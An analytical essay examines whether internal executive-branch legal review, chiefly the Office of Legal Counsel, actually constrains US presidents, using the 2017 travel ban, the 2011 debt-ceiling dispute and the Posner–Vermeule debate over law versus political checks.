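# Whether Internal Executive Legal Review Actually Constrains Presidents

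## What is internal legal review, and who carries it out?

In internal legal review, people who work inside the executive branch examine whether a planned or past executive action is legal. In the United States federal government, most of these people are lawyers, and the president can remove the senior ones from their posts. They can tell a president that his plan breaks the law, but they cannot stop him. Lawyers and political scientists have long disagreed about whether such advice changes what presidents do or mainly justifies decisions they have already made.

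The practice goes back to George Washington's administration. The Constitution requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", and Washington at first hoped that judges would tell him what the law required. In 1793 his secretary of state, Thomas Jefferson, asked the Supreme Court what the country's treaties obliged it to do while Britain and France were at war. The justices declined to answer, and Chief Justice John Jay pointed out that the Constitution already lets the president request opinions from the heads of his own departments. *Principles to Guide the Office of Legal Counsel* (Dellinger, Johnsen, Moss and colleagues, 2004) retells the episode to explain why the job of advising the president on the law fell to the attorney general and, in recent decades, to an office within the Justice Department.

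### The reviewing offices

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) carries out internal legal review. Johnsen (2007), who had been its acting head a decade earlier, wrote in *All the President's Lawyers* that it had about two dozen lawyers, most of them career employees under a few political appointees. According to OLC's *About the Office*, its lawyers advise the president and all executive agencies, typically on questions that are especially complex or on which agencies disagree, and they review every executive order before the president issues it. Otherwise, they mostly answer questions that other officials bring to them. An official who expects an unwelcome answer may therefore be tempted not to ask, as Dellinger and colleagues warned.

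The White House counsel, the president's own staff lawyer, is among those who can ask the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) a legal question. An agency that wants a written opinion normally has to send its own detailed legal analysis with the request. *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010), a memorandum to OLC staff from David Barron, then the office's acting head, does not require this of the White House counsel.

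Departments and agencies have their own general counsels, who advise agency leaders on the statutes they administer. Judge advocates are uniformed military lawyers who advise commanders on matters including targets and detention. Federal statute forbids Defense Department officials to interfere with the independent legal advice of the most senior judge advocates. An inspector general, who usually becomes involved later than these lawyers, investigates an agency's conduct from inside and reports to both the agency's head and Congress.

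| Office | Who appoints | Who can remove | When it usually acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of OLC, an assistant attorney general | President, with Senate confirmation | President, at will | Before the event |
| White House counsel | President alone | President, at will | Before the event |
| General counsel of a cabinet department | President, usually with Senate confirmation | President, at will | Before and during |
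| Top judge advocate of a military service | President, with Senate confirmation | President, from the post | Before and during |
| Inspector general of a large agency | President, with Senate confirmation | President, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and reasons | After the event |

Senate confirmation matters less in practice than the table suggests, because acting officials often run these offices. An acting head or a deputy signed all four OLC memoranda discussed in this section (1981, 2005, 2010 and 2017).

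### One executive order, from draft to signature

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to the officials under him. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) traces the usual process for issuing one to President Kennedy's *Executive Order 11030* (1962). That order is still in force, with amendments. A draft goes first to the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the staff that coordinates budgets and policy for the president. If the director approves it, he sends it to the attorney general for review of its "form and legality," which the attorney general has delegated to OLC. The Office of the Federal Register then checks the style and typing and sends the draft to the president.

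Executive Order 13769, which President Trump signed on 27 January 2017, shows how internal legal review can work under pressure. The order suspended entry to the United States for nationals of seven countries for 90 days and halted refugee admissions for 120. The Domestic Policy Council, a White House body, drafted it, which was somewhat unusual. Rosenblum's *Pluralizing the Executive* cites the political scientist Andrew Rudalevige, who found that the president's staff drives only about 20% of executive orders unilaterally, while agencies largely formulate over 40%. Significant orders come from the White House more often than others do.

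An agency's general counsel can normally object at the next stage, OMB's "central clearance." OMB has put proposed orders through this process since as early as the 1930s (Rudalevige 2020), and it circulates drafts to the agencies they affect. The general counsel's office often reads the draft and sends back legal edits, but it cannot veto the order. A guide on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog explains that OMB's staff signal to the sponsor which comments matter and which the sponsor can ignore.

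This stage barely happened for Executive Order 13769 in January 2017. OMB found a single record of having reviewed the order, according to Protect Democracy's *FOIA Responses from OMB and OLC about Immigration Executive Order* (2018), an advocacy group's summary of documents it sued to obtain. The acting general counsel of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which would have to enforce the order, had no real chance to object. Joseph Maher, who held that post, first saw a draft about an hour before the signing, although the secretary had seen two that week, according to the DHS inspector general's *DHS Implementation of Executive Order #13769* (2018).

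The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) reviewed the order in a hurry. Records that Protect Democracy obtained show that OLC's lawyers received the draft late on a Sunday night, had at least five orders to review, and wrote to each other of being in "crunch time". On the day the president signed the order, OLC's acting head, Curtis Gannon, sent the office's *Proposed Executive Order Entitled, "Protecting the Nation from Foreign Terrorist Entry"* (2017), which summarised the order's provisions and approved it "with respect to form and legality" without giving a reason.

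It is unclear how much to read into that silence. Steven Bradbury, who had led OLC under President George W. Bush, told BuzzFeed News in *Here's The Justice Department Memo On Trump's Refugee And Travel Immigration Ban* that the memo was consistent with the usual process. A Justice Department spokesman told The Washington Times (2017) that by long practice such memos contain no substantive analysis, so the lawyers may have analysed more than they wrote down. But OLC has sometimes written more. In the office's *Proposed Executive Order Entitled "Federal Regulation"* (1981), Larry Simms, then acting head, took ten printed pages to explain why President Reagan had the power to make agencies weigh the costs and benefits of their regulations. He also warned that agencies which suspended finished rules indefinitely would generally have to invite public comment first. Nobody can check the reasoning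 behind the 2017 approval in that way, and DHS OIG noted that Gannon had not addressed the due process rights of green card holders, which caused trouble almost at once.

If Gannon had refused, the draft could still have gone to the president. Kennedy's order allows this when OMB or the attorney general disapproves a draft, provided that a statement of the reasons goes with it. An objection at this stage therefore guarantees only that the president receives the reasons, and he can still sign. He can also amend Kennedy's order or depart from it, since it is itself only an executive order.

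President Trump signed the order at 4:43 p.m. DHS took the position that because OLC had cleared the order, it was fully binding and DHS officers had to enforce it unless a court ruled otherwise. Three days after the signing, Sally Yates, who oversaw OLC as acting attorney general, told Justice Department lawyers not to defend the order because she did not think it was lawful. The president dismissed her that evening.

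The inspector general's report, which members of Congress had requested, came out almost a year after the order was signed. The investigators interviewed more than 160 people. They focused on how officials had carried out the order and expressly gave no opinion on whether it was lawful. They concluded that border officials had violated two court orders by keeping travellers off flights. DHS disagreed, and it held the draft report for over three months before returning it with comments and redactions.

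The process worked badly that week, but that week is not a good guide to how it usually works. Tara Grove, a law professor, interviewed White House officials from four administrations and found that agencies were heavily involved in most presidential directives, according to another post for the Yale Journal on Regulation.

### Why officials treat OLC's opinions as binding

No statute makes an OLC opinion binding on the rest of the executive branch. The Judiciary Act of 1789 gave the attorney general the task of advising on questions of law, and the attorney general has delegated it to OLC. Regulations require agencies to bring their legal disputes with each other to OLC. Beyond that, OLC's authority rests on tradition, as Johnsen acknowledges, but the tradition is strong. She writes that cabinet officers, the military and career administrators must ordinarily follow an OLC opinion however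 much they dislike it.

OLC's own leaders have acknowledged in writing that its opinions have limited force. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Best Practices for OLC Opinions* (2005), Bradbury called the opinions controlling "subject to the President's authority under the Constitution." He also wrote that when an agency whose head the president can dismiss only for cause asks for an opinion, OLC first obtains the agency's written agreement to follow it. Barron kept this precaution in 2010. It suggests that the system depends on the president's ability to direct and dismiss the officials who receive the advice.

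By the same logic, the president or the attorney general can overrule OLC. Johnsen notes that the president can do so either by formal direction or by declining to follow the advice. She calls this exceedingly rare and argues that it is lawful only when the person overruling OLC believes in good faith that it misread the law. On her view, if OLC told the CIA that it could not waterboard a detainee, a president who overrode the opinion because he wanted the information would breach his constitutional duty. She may well be right, but nobody inside the executive branch can enforce that condition against the president.

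The president has the final say on what the law means only within the executive branch. In his 1981 memo, Simms accepted that a president may warn an appointee of dismissal for not following his policies, but insisted that the president may not generally direct agencies to cross limits set by Congress. Courts can hold the president to those limits when a case reaches them.

Clarke and Epps, in *The Practice of Executive Constitutionalism*, find that this system resembles a court in some ways. Executive lawyers publish reasoned opinions, follow precedent and avoid abstract questions. But the system also differs from a court, since officials sometimes comply with statutory provisions they consider unconstitutional, such as requirements to get a congressional committee's approval, which are invalid under the Supreme Court's reasoning in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Clarke and Epps consider the practice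 a real and partly successful attempt to implement the rule of law. They add that presidents and their lawyers apparently invented much of it in the last few decades, so a later administration could run it very differently. They also note that the second Trump administration appears to have bypassed parts of it.

### The best view of the law and the president's aims

Barron's 2010 memorandum gives OLC's lawyers two instructions that are in tension. He told them to give their best understanding of what the law requires, "not simply an advocate's defense" of what an agency or the administration wants, even if the answer gets in the way of policy. But he also wrote that their analyses may reflect the office's responsibility to help the executive branch do its work and to further "the objectives of the President", as far as the law allows.

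One can read these as a sequence in which the lawyer first works out honestly whether the plan is lawful and then, if it is not, helps to find a version that is. Barron asked the staff to recommend lawful alternatives, which a court would not do. But he also allowed the president's objectives to influence the legal analysis itself, and barred only analysis "designed merely to advance" policy preferences. This hardly matters when a statute is clear. But as Johnsen observes, questions tend to reach OLC when the law is not entirely clear and the White House cares about the answer. In those cases, a lawyer who wants to help could sincerely come to believe that the helpful reading is the best one.

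Barron's sentence about facilitating the president's objectives comes almost word for word from the 2004 principles. Nineteen former OLC lawyers, including Barron, wrote those principles to condemn advocacy presented as legal advice, after the leak of an OLC opinion that defined torture very narrowly. Bradbury's 2005 memorandum has no such sentence and describes OLC's interest as simply giving the correct answer on the law. But Bradbury's lawyers generally showed draft opinions to the attorney general's office and, in most cases, to the agency that had requested the opinion, whereas Barron wrote that OLC does not ordinarily circulate drafts outside the office. Barron's detailed procedures cover only signed opinions, even though OLC frequently gives controlling advice orally or by e-mail.

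### Why courts often never reach the question

Judges intervened quickly against the 2017 order. A federal court in New York stayed removals under it on the Saturday night, and a court in Washington State halted enforcement nationwide within a week. Travellers detained at airports had an obvious injury to complain of, and the order was public.

Many executive decisions cannot be challenged in court. A plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury caused by the challenged action, and Johnsen points out that no one may have standing to challenge some clearly unlawful actions. Under the political question doctrine, judges decline to decide matters that they think the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president. Disputes over the use of military force are a common example. The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence on national security grounds, which can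 end a case. A plaintiff who overcomes these obstacles may still face judges who defer to the president, or years of litigation while the policy remains in effect.

Secrecy can stop lawsuits before they start, because people cannot sue over a programme they have never heard of. Leaks, not lawsuits, first exposed the Bush administration's interrogation opinions, its surveillance outside the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and its secret prisons. Even opinions that are public can escape court review. Clarke and Epps cite OLC opinions on religion from the first Trump administration that still bind the executive branch and that courts have hardly addressed.

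Dellinger and colleagues concluded that the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) has the greatest duty on questions that courts don't review. A lawyer who treats "lawful" as meaning "likely to escape judicial condemnation" tells the president only what he can get away with. When courts don't review a question, OLC's answer may be final, as Barron also recognised.

Outsiders will often not see that answer. Barron set a presumption in favour of publishing significant opinions, but made exceptions for classified material and confidential legal advice. His example of confidential advice was an agency that proposes an action, hears from OLC that it would be illegal, and drops it. He reasoned that if OLC routinely published such advice, officials would stop asking early enough for it to help. The 2004 group accepted the same exception. It is a sensible way to encourage officials to ask, but it leaves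 out of the published record many cases in which OLC objected and the plan was dropped.

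## What would show that legal advice constrained a president?

Even a complete archive of OLC's advice, including its confidential advice, would not show whether the advice affected a president's decisions. Suppose a memo told a president that his plan was illegal, and he then dropped it. The memo may have persuaded him, or he may have dropped the plan because his party disliked it or it had become too expensive. Telling these explanations apart requires first defining what it would mean for law to constrain a president.

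### A low bar

In *Presidential Power, Historical Practice, and Legal Constraint* (2013), law professors Bradley and Morrison proposed that law constrains a president "when it exerts some force on decisionmaking because of its status as law." The law must be capable of settling some decisions, though it need not settle every one. A legal rule does not constrain a president who would set it aside whenever it conflicted with his policy or political interests, no matter how often his conduct happens to match it.

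Suppose a president wants to move money between two programmes without asking Congress. His political advisers think the move would gain him about as much support as it would lose him, and his lawyers tell him that a statute forbids it. If he drops the idea because of the statute, law has constrained him. This meets the definition even if he might have gone ahead for a large political gain, because the statute decided the matter when the other considerations were close.

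Bradley and Morrison acknowledge that this is a low bar, and that law which mattered only in near ties would be a weak constraint at best. They set it there because they are asking only whether law constrains presidents at all, not how much, and they do not claim that the constraint is sufficient. Their definition alone therefore cannot establish whether legal advice would stop a determined president, since that depends on how strong the constraint is.

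The definition also covers a president who obeys the law only out of self-interest. A president may accept the law as binding on him, the attitude that the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart described, or he may be what the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes called a "bad man", who cares only about what will happen to him if he breaks the law. Bradley and Morrison count both, as long as the consequences are worse because the act is illegal. For example, if members of Congress attack a president harder over an unpopular war because he started it unlawfully, the extra hostility is a legal constraint, while the hostility he would have faced over a lawful war is only political. Pildes (2012), in *How Much Does Law Constrain the President?*, likewise argues that a president who considers only consequences still has strong reasons to comply with the law.

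This seems right to me as an account of law, but it doesn't separate the effect of legal advice from the effect of the law itself. Law can constrain a president without his lawyers, because he can read a statute himself or worry about what a court will do. Legal advice constrains him only if it adds to that. To see whether it does, we have to compare what he did with what he would have done if the lawyers had said yes, or if nobody had asked them.

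### Why constraint is hard to observe

A president who obeys the law because it is the law looks the same from outside as one who obeys it for political reasons. Bradley and Morrison call this problem observational equivalence. Violations are also hard to interpret, since a president who breaks the law may have given it weight but decided that something else mattered more. Even a president who exceeds his legal authority may have felt that he needed a plausible legal defence, and they suggest this may have been true of President Obama in the 2011 military operation in Libya.

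This makes the claim that law constrains presidents hard to test. A president may obey the law without being constrained by it, or be constrained to some degree and still break it. A list of times when presidents kept or broke the law therefore cannot show whether it constrained them, and researchers need evidence about how the president reached his decision.

Researchers also need to know what the law was, which people often dispute. Presidents rarely admit to breaking the law and usually argue that it doesn't require what their critics say it does. When such a dispute is genuine and reasonable, Bradley and Morrison decline to describe the president's action as noncompliance. That is fair to presidents, but it makes the finding depend heavily on who decides which arguments are reasonable. OLC says that it looks for the best view of the law, whereas Congress and the press may care more about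 whether the president's position is plausible. An administration in a hurry could require only that its position be plausible, and then stretch what counts as plausible.

Another complication is that past practice helps determine the law of presidential power. The more closely the law follows what presidents have done, the more their conduct complies with it by definition. Bradley and Morrison reply that practice usually counts only if it has been consistent over time and Congress has gone along with it. They concede that the law could hardly constrain a president if it allowed any reading he preferred. But uncertain law can still constrain a president, who may hold back because his lawyers tell him that an argument is available but weak.

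Many plans also disappear before anyone writes them down. An aide suggests something in a meeting, a lawyer says it would be illegal, and nobody raises it again. Bradley and Morrison think that the actions presidents never took may far outnumber the ones they took, and that researchers will find them extremely difficult to identify. Finding one doesn't show why it failed, because an illegal idea may have been dropped for being unpopular or impractical rather than illegal.

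When records exist, the executive branch often keeps them secret. Conor Clarke worked at OLC from 2017 to 2023, yet he and Daniel Epps based the views in *The Practice of Executive Constitutionalism* only on public materials. Officials seldom explain publicly why they did not act, and those who do explain have reasons to slant their accounts. A president looks good when he says he respects the law, and he may find it convenient to blame his lawyers for a refusal he wanted to give anyway. Insiders reveal more as the years pass, but their recollections can also be self-serving.

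### The debt ceiling in 2011

The debt ceiling is Congress's statutory limit on federal borrowing. In the summer of 2011 it stood at $14.3 trillion, and Congress had until 2 August to raise it, according to WHYY's *The 14th Amendment and the debt ceiling*. While Republican leaders in Congress and the Obama administration fought over the terms, some commentators urged the president to borrow without Congress's permission.

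Many of them relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, under which the validity of the public debt, "authorized by law", may not be questioned. The clause was meant to protect the Union's debts after the Civil War. Former president Bill Clinton endorsed the argument, The American Prospect (2011) reported. On 22 July, someone asked Obama about it at a town hall meeting at the University of Maryland. According to Point of Order's *Obama Could Face Sophie's Choice as Country Approaches Debt Limit*, he replied that he had talked to his lawyers and they did not think it was "a winning argument". He kept seeking an increase in the debt limit from Congress and eventually got one.

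Legal advice appears to have constrained Obama when he faced a possible default. He asked his lawyers about a way to avoid it, they doubted that it was legal, and he did not use it. If their doubts contributed to his decision, law constrained him under Bradley and Morrison's definition.

The law's uncertainty would not matter. ABA Journal's *Law Profs Debate Whether 14th Amendment Makes Debt Ceiling Unconstitutional* reported that law professors disagreed about the argument at the time. Neil Buchanan and Michael Dorf argued that the president could not obey all of Congress's instructions on how much to spend, tax and borrow, and that ignoring the borrowing limit would be the least unconstitutional choice. Laurence Tribe and others objected that the Constitution gives Congress the power to borrow. Michael McConnell, a retired federal judge, told GBH's *White House Dismisses Constitutional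 Challenge in Debt Ceiling Saga* (2012) that the important words in the Fourteenth Amendment's debt clause were "authorized by law", and that he had never seen a remotely persuasive argument for borrowing without Congress.

Obama's lawyers may have thought the argument was not even plausible. Or, as Bradley and Morrison suggest, some of them may have found it minimally plausible but feared the president's opponents could reasonably accuse him of acting illegally. In either case, law would have constrained him if the argument's weakness affected what he did.

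It is hard to credit legal advice for Obama's decision not to borrow above the debt ceiling without Congress, because he had other reasons for it. HuffPost reported a belief that bypassing Congress would be politically disastrous. Obama also had a bargaining reason to rule the idea out, since members of Congress would feel less pressure to raise the ceiling if they thought he could manage without them. There is little sign that he ever wanted to borrow without Congress.

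Obama's later explanation makes the lawyers' role look smaller. When the issue returned in October 2013, he gave reporters an objection that didn't depend on the legal analysis. In remarks reproduced in Daily Kos' *The President Restates That There Are No 14th Amendment Tricks* (2013), he said that a legal controversy over the Treasury's authority to issue debt would be damaging "even if that were constitutional", because the litigation would take a long time and make people nervous.

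That is a practical reason, but law is part of it. Investors would be nervous because they could not be sure the new debt was legal. Bradley and Morrison make a similar point about the bond markets in 2011, and argue that legal uncertainty can affect a president's decision by making his policy more likely to fail. So law may well have constrained Obama in their sense, but it is much less clear that his lawyers' advice did. He could have learned from a newspaper that the argument was controversial, and his 2013 remarks suggest he would have refused even if OLC had told him he would be within his rights.

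There is some evidence on the other side. H. Jefferson Powell, who had served as a deputy assistant attorney general, said in 2012 that one might well assume that the lawyers had told policymakers that the newspaper articles proposing these fixes "were not responsible legal arguments", and that this advice was at least part of the reason. In December 2012 the White House press secretary said that the administration did not believe that the Fourteenth Amendment gave the president this power. Both statements support the view that the lawyers had serious doubts, but they do not show that Obama would have acted differently without those doubts.

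The advice itself might help answer this, but it is secret. Talking Points Memo's *OLC Gave Guidance To Obama On 14th Amendment During Debt Ceiling Showdown* describes the outlet's request for any final OLC memo on the question. The Justice Department said that it had four relevant documents and withheld them all, citing privileges for internal deliberations, legal advice and presidential communications. Even if the documents firmly rejected the argument, Obama would still have had other reasons not to use it. I think the episode is decent evidence that his lawyers doubted the argument, but weak evidence that their doubts changed what he did.

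### Why approval rates settle little

Bradley and Morrison warn that the rate at which OLC approves proposals in its written opinions won't give a fully accurate picture of how far the office constrains the White House. Even if OLC approved nearly everything officials sent it, that would not by itself show that it is a rubber stamp. The same warning applies to any count of its published opinions.

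An invented example shows how badly an approval rate can mislead. Suppose officials in each of two administrations think up 100 proposals, 40 of them unlawful. Each administration has one legal office, which never rejects a lawful proposal.

Suppose officials draft 100 proposals, 40 of them unlawful. Office A has a reputation for refusing unlawful plans, so officials abandon 30 of the unlawful proposals without submitting them. The office receives the other 70 and rejects 5 of the 10 that are unlawful. Office B has no such reputation, so officials submit all 100, and it rejects 7.

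| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful proposals that officials abandon before review | 30 | 0 |
| Proposals submitted | 70 | 100 |
| Proposals rejected | 5 | 7 |
| Proposals approved | 65 (93%) | 93 (93%) |
| Unlawful proposals stopped | 35 | 7 |
| Unlawful proposals approved | 5 | 33 |

Both offices approve 93% of what they receive, but Office A's review stopped 35 of the 40 unlawful plans, while Office B's stopped 7. Someone who looked only at rejections would conclude that Office B was slightly stricter, because it rejected plans more often.

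The example assumes that officials who expect a refusal give up, which may overstate Office A's effect. They might instead go ahead without asking, as the former OLC lawyers who wrote the 2004 principles feared. If officials had carried out those 30 plans anyway, Office A would have stopped only 5, and its approval rate would still be 93%. Officials might also have dropped some lawful plans because of Office A's reputation, a drawback of review that the approval rate does not measure either.

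Approvals can also conceal influence when OLC's lawyers tell an agency that its plan is unlawful and help it write a lawful version. The record may then contain only an approval, and a researcher who had only the final opinion could not tell this from a case in which the lawyers changed nothing. In real cases, people also disagree about which proposals were unlawful, and OLC's own opinion is often part of the disagreement.

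A high approval rate is equally compatible with Office A and Office B, so none of this shows that OLC resembles Office A. Telling which one it resembles requires evidence about particular decisions, including what happened before the lawyers signed anything.

### Four questions for each case

To judge whether lawyers constrained a president in a particular episode, it helps to ask what the president wanted, what the lawyers said, what the government then did, and what other than the legal advice could explain what it did.

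The first question is how much the president wanted to act, because giving up something he barely wanted shows very little about whether legal advice constrained him. The debt ceiling is a poor test partly for this reason. A case is more informative if he had already ordered the action or had fought for it against other advisers, since either suggests that he strongly wanted it.

The lawyers' exact words and their timing also matter. Lawyers may tell a president that a plan is illegal or only that it is legally risky, and the president may report either as a no. A memo written before the decision is better evidence than a recollection from years later. If the lawyers approved the plan, they may still have constrained the president by requiring changes first.

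After a legal objection, the government may narrow the plan, delay it, or drop it and bring it back under another name, rather than simply going ahead or stopping. The president may also find a different lawyer who will approve it. An objection that holds for a month constrains a president less than one that holds for the rest of the term, though both would pass Bradley and Morrison's test if the law's status as law made the difference.

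The remaining question, about other explanations, is usually the hardest. Bradley and Morrison suggest looking for cases in which Congress resists a president on legal grounds, then approves the same action once he addresses those concerns. One can look for the same pattern inside the executive branch. If a president changes only the part of a plan that his lawyers called illegal, politics is a less likely explanation, because opponents of the policy would probably have disliked all of it. The inference is stronger when the plan is secret, because he gains little public credit for changing it.

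## Why do some scholars hold that law barely binds presidents?

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, law professors at Chicago and Harvard, argued in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that law mostly does not hold presidents back. They think the important limits come from voters and public opinion rather than from statutes, courts or Congress. If they are right, searching particular cases for legal constraint makes little sense. A government lawyer who tells the president that a plan is illegal would at most be predicting political trouble, which a good pollster could do better.

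Posner and Vermeule attack a view they call liberal legalism, which holds that legislatures govern and that law does and should constrain the executive. Huq (2012), in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, counts five of their book's six chapters as attacks on this view. The remaining chapter explains the political limits that Posner and Vermeule would put in law's place.

### Congress delegates power and acts late

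These scholars first argue that agencies know more than members of Congress about most of what they regulate, and that Congress can deal with only a few subjects at a time. Congress therefore passes broad statutes that leave the main choices to the executive branch, and these accumulate over the years. *The Credible Executive* (Posner and Vermeule 2006) adds that a president also gains power when Congress does nothing, because he can act alone if he knows that Congress is too divided to overrule him. In an emergency that Congress did not foresee, it needs the executive's speed and secrecy, and it grants the executive new powers afterward.

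Posner and Vermeule use the 2008 financial crisis as one of their examples. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt that September, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve wanted far more money to stop the panic. Congress debated the request, then gave them new authority. Posner and Vermeule conclude that Congress pushed back somewhat, but that events and the executive's proposals drove what it did.

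Huq uses the same episode to argue against them. On 25 September, congressional leaders meeting at the White House heard that the Federal Reserve had reached the limits of its legal authority. The meeting broke up in disarray, and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson went down on one knee to beg Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, for legislation. Huq reasons that if an administration could ever do without Congress, it should have been then, because the subject was highly technical and the danger seemed immediate.

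Congress gave way once Paulson asked, as Posner and Vermeule would predict, but he apparently believed that he had to ask. Law can be the reason for such a belief even if Congress then approves nearly everything. His motives are less clear, since he may also have wanted Congress to share the blame if the rescue failed.

Scholars also disagree about Congress's response to September 11. Congress authorised military force within a week of the attacks and passed the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance powers, about a month later. Posner and Vermeule see a passive Congress. Mortenson (2014), in *Law Matters, Even to the Executive*, replies that both laws gave President Bush less authority than he had first sought. Congress later restricted interrogation methods while Bush's own party controlled it, and it forbade the Pentagon to spend money on transferring detainees, which stopped President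 Obama from emptying the Guantánamo Bay prison.

Huq thinks that law is strongest over money. An 1849 statute requires agencies to pay the money they receive into the Treasury, and the Anti-Deficiency Act forbids them to spend more than Congress has appropriated, with civil and criminal penalties for violations. Together they make it hard for a president to pay for a project Congress has refused to fund. By Huq's own account, the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which limits a president's power to withhold money Congress has appropriated, has a weaker record, because President Ford soon found creative ways to read it. Liberal Currents' *Reconstructing the Executive Branch*, an opinion essay from early in the second year of President Trump's second term, lists unlawful impoundment among his many violations and concludes that neither norms nor law can fully check such a president. The impoundment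 example weakens Huq's case in the area where he thought it strongest, although hardly anyone claims that law checks presidents fully.

Huq also notes that presidents rarely get most of what they ask Congress for, and that George W. Bush's legislative agenda was half the size of Richard Nixon's in his first term. He concedes that this could mean only that Congress can refuse a president new powers, while doing little to control the powers he already has. That reading would fit Posner and Vermeule's argument. It would also weaken the case that internal legal review constrains presidents, since much of the advice a president's lawyers give is about how he may use powers he already has or claims to have.

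### Courts defer, and statutes leave room

Posner and Vermeule think judges wait during a crisis because they know they have less information than the executive and fear losing public support if they overrule it. They describe the courts as conspicuously silent about counterterrorism between 2001 and 2004, and report that judicial orders accounted for fewer than 4% of releases from Guantánamo.

Mortenson answers that lower courts were active in those years, and that the Supreme Court decided *Hamdi* and *Rasul* less than three years after the detainees' lawyers sued. Those rulings pushed the administration to set up tribunals to review detentions. After another ruling in 2008, detainees could ask federal judges to decide whether their detention was lawful. By October 2013, they had won 32 of these cases and lost 27.

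The 4% figure has the same defect as OLC's approval rate. It counts only releases that judges ordered, so it omits detainees whom officials freed because they expected to lose in court. Yaser Hamdi is a likely example. The administration released him within months of the Supreme Court's ruling that he could contest his detention, and so never had to prove its case against him. The Pentagon said only that national security no longer required it to hold him. The timing favours Mortenson's view that the ruling led to his release, but nobody can say how many of the other releases had the same cause. Mortenson also accepts that judges often defer on national security. In 2012, the secret court that reviews intelligence surveillance refused none of the 1,800 orders the government requested.

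Posner and Vermeule also argue in their book that the statutes Congress passes to control the executive in general do little to constrain it. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets people challenge agencies' decisions in court, but Posner and Vermeule argue that its exceptions and flexible standards leave agencies free to do much as they like. Judges can then uphold an agency's action and preserve what the two scholars call a "facade of lawfulness."

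These scholars cite the War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed in 1973 to stop presidents from waging war without its approval, as a restriction that weakened over time. In their account, public anger at a president leads Congress to pass a restrictive statute, the anger fades, and the next president acts before Congress can respond. The Resolution had much less effect by the time Clinton bombed Kosovo and Obama used force in Libya. Congress can rarely restore the limits because opponents can block a new law at many stages and the president's party usually has reason to help him. Mortenson accepts much of this account.

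Huq suspects that Posner and Vermeule picked cases in which legal constraints failed. He argues that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act regulated government eavesdropping effectively until at least 2001, and that lawsuits under the Freedom of Information Act forced the government to release documents about the abuse of detainees. But he also selected his examples, and he admits that scholars have no agreed baseline for deciding when Congress has won. Mortenson quotes a review in which Saikrishna Prakash of the University of Virginia and Michael Ramsey find the book's thesis overstated. They say that law constrains the president quite a bit in many areas and hardly at all in some. Their view fits the examples better than either extreme, though it leaves open which areas are which.

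Some of the claims in Posner and Vermeule's book draw on a more radical idea from Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who became a Nazi official. Somebody has to decide whether a case falls under a rule, and Schmitt concluded from this that the rule does not limit the decision and that what matters is who makes it. Mortenson replies that this doesn't follow, because a rule against unreasonable conduct still excludes a great deal, even though it leaves hard cases at the edges. He adds that Jack Goldsmith, as head of OLC, spent months trying and failing to find a lawful basis for a counterterrorism programme that he wanted to continue.

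Mortenson may be refuting more than Posner and Vermeule need to claim. They say they can do without Schmitt's more abstract claims. Their argument would still hold if the law on presidential power were so loose that a president's lawyers could nearly always find an argument for what he most wanted to do. Bruce Ackerman, another critic of the modern presidency, fears something close to that.

### Credibility in place of law

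If law does so little, something else must explain why presidents hold back. Posner and Vermeule argue that a president needs people to trust him. Voters want to give wide powers to a "well-motivated" president, meaning one who would choose what they would choose if they knew what he knows. But a president with worse motives will make the same promises. To earn their trust, a well-motivated president therefore has to do something that a badly motivated one would be unwilling to do.

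For example, suppose that public trust is worth 10 points to any president, and that he can earn it by giving opponents from the other party jobs in which they will see his secret plans. An honest president loses 4 points by doing this, because he has to compromise with them, while a dishonest one loses 15, because they would expose him. The honest president makes the appointments and comes out 6 points ahead. The dishonest one refuses, because he would end up 5 points behind. The appointments work as a signal because trust is worth more than the honest president loses by making them, but less than the dishonest one would lose.

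Posner and Vermeule give examples of presidents who took steps that made them easier to trust. Franklin Roosevelt put two prominent Republicans, Henry Stimson and Frank Knox, in charge of the War and Navy Departments, where they could raise the alarm if his war strategy departed from the public interest. George H.W. Bush sought the United Nations' approval before driving Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, and the support of countries with different interests made his account of the threat more believable. Presidents also want to be re-elected, and those in their second term care about their place in history.

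Huq points out that this kind of restraint works best on the presidents who need it least. In the example, the dishonest president keeps his secrets. Voters may punish him at the next election, but he can do as he likes until then, and in a second term he cannot run again.

A more damaging objection is that the political constraint Posner and Vermeule describe depends partly on the legal constraint they play down. They say that a president needs the public's trust because he needs its support to get money and legal authority from Congress. But a president whom law did not limit would not need legal authority from Congress. Huq adds that public opposition often achieves little without institutions behind it, as when tens of thousands of people marched against the Iraq War in 2003 and the war went ahead.

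Public opinion is also a poor safeguard when most people support the abuse. The removal of the Cherokee from Georgia and the internment of Japanese Americans both had broad public support, and Congress approved both. Posner told Huq that by "abuse" the book means departing from what the median voter wants, not violating constitutional rights. By that standard, political checks could work perfectly while a president carried out a popular but plainly unconstitutional plan. A legal adviser who objected to the plan would provide a check that elections do not.

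On 22 July 2011, during the debt ceiling fight, Posner and Vermeule argued in the New York Times that Obama should raise the ceiling on his own, partly because the public would support him. He did not, and Huq counts this against their theory that law barely binds presidents. It is weak evidence, though, because Obama had practical reasons for holding back.

### Does anyone reward obedience or punish illegality?

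Posner and Vermeule assume that presidents calculate consequences. Pildes thinks that even such presidents would obey the law far more often than Posner and Vermeule's book implies. The book's own theory suggests one reason. If a president wants to show good faith by making a sacrifice, obeying an inconvenient law is an obvious way to do so. Huq finds a similar idea in Jean Bodin, a sixteenth-century theorist of monarchy, who argued that even an absolute ruler gets more cooperation from officials and subjects if he accepts legal limits.

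Mortenson offers some evidence from the 2011 intervention in Libya. The United Nations Security Council authorised force but limited it, and its approval helped Obama's administration hold a coalition together. Yet the same operation is a standard example of the War Powers Resolution's weakness. A president can evidently gain trust by accepting one set of legal limits while another set does little to constrain him.

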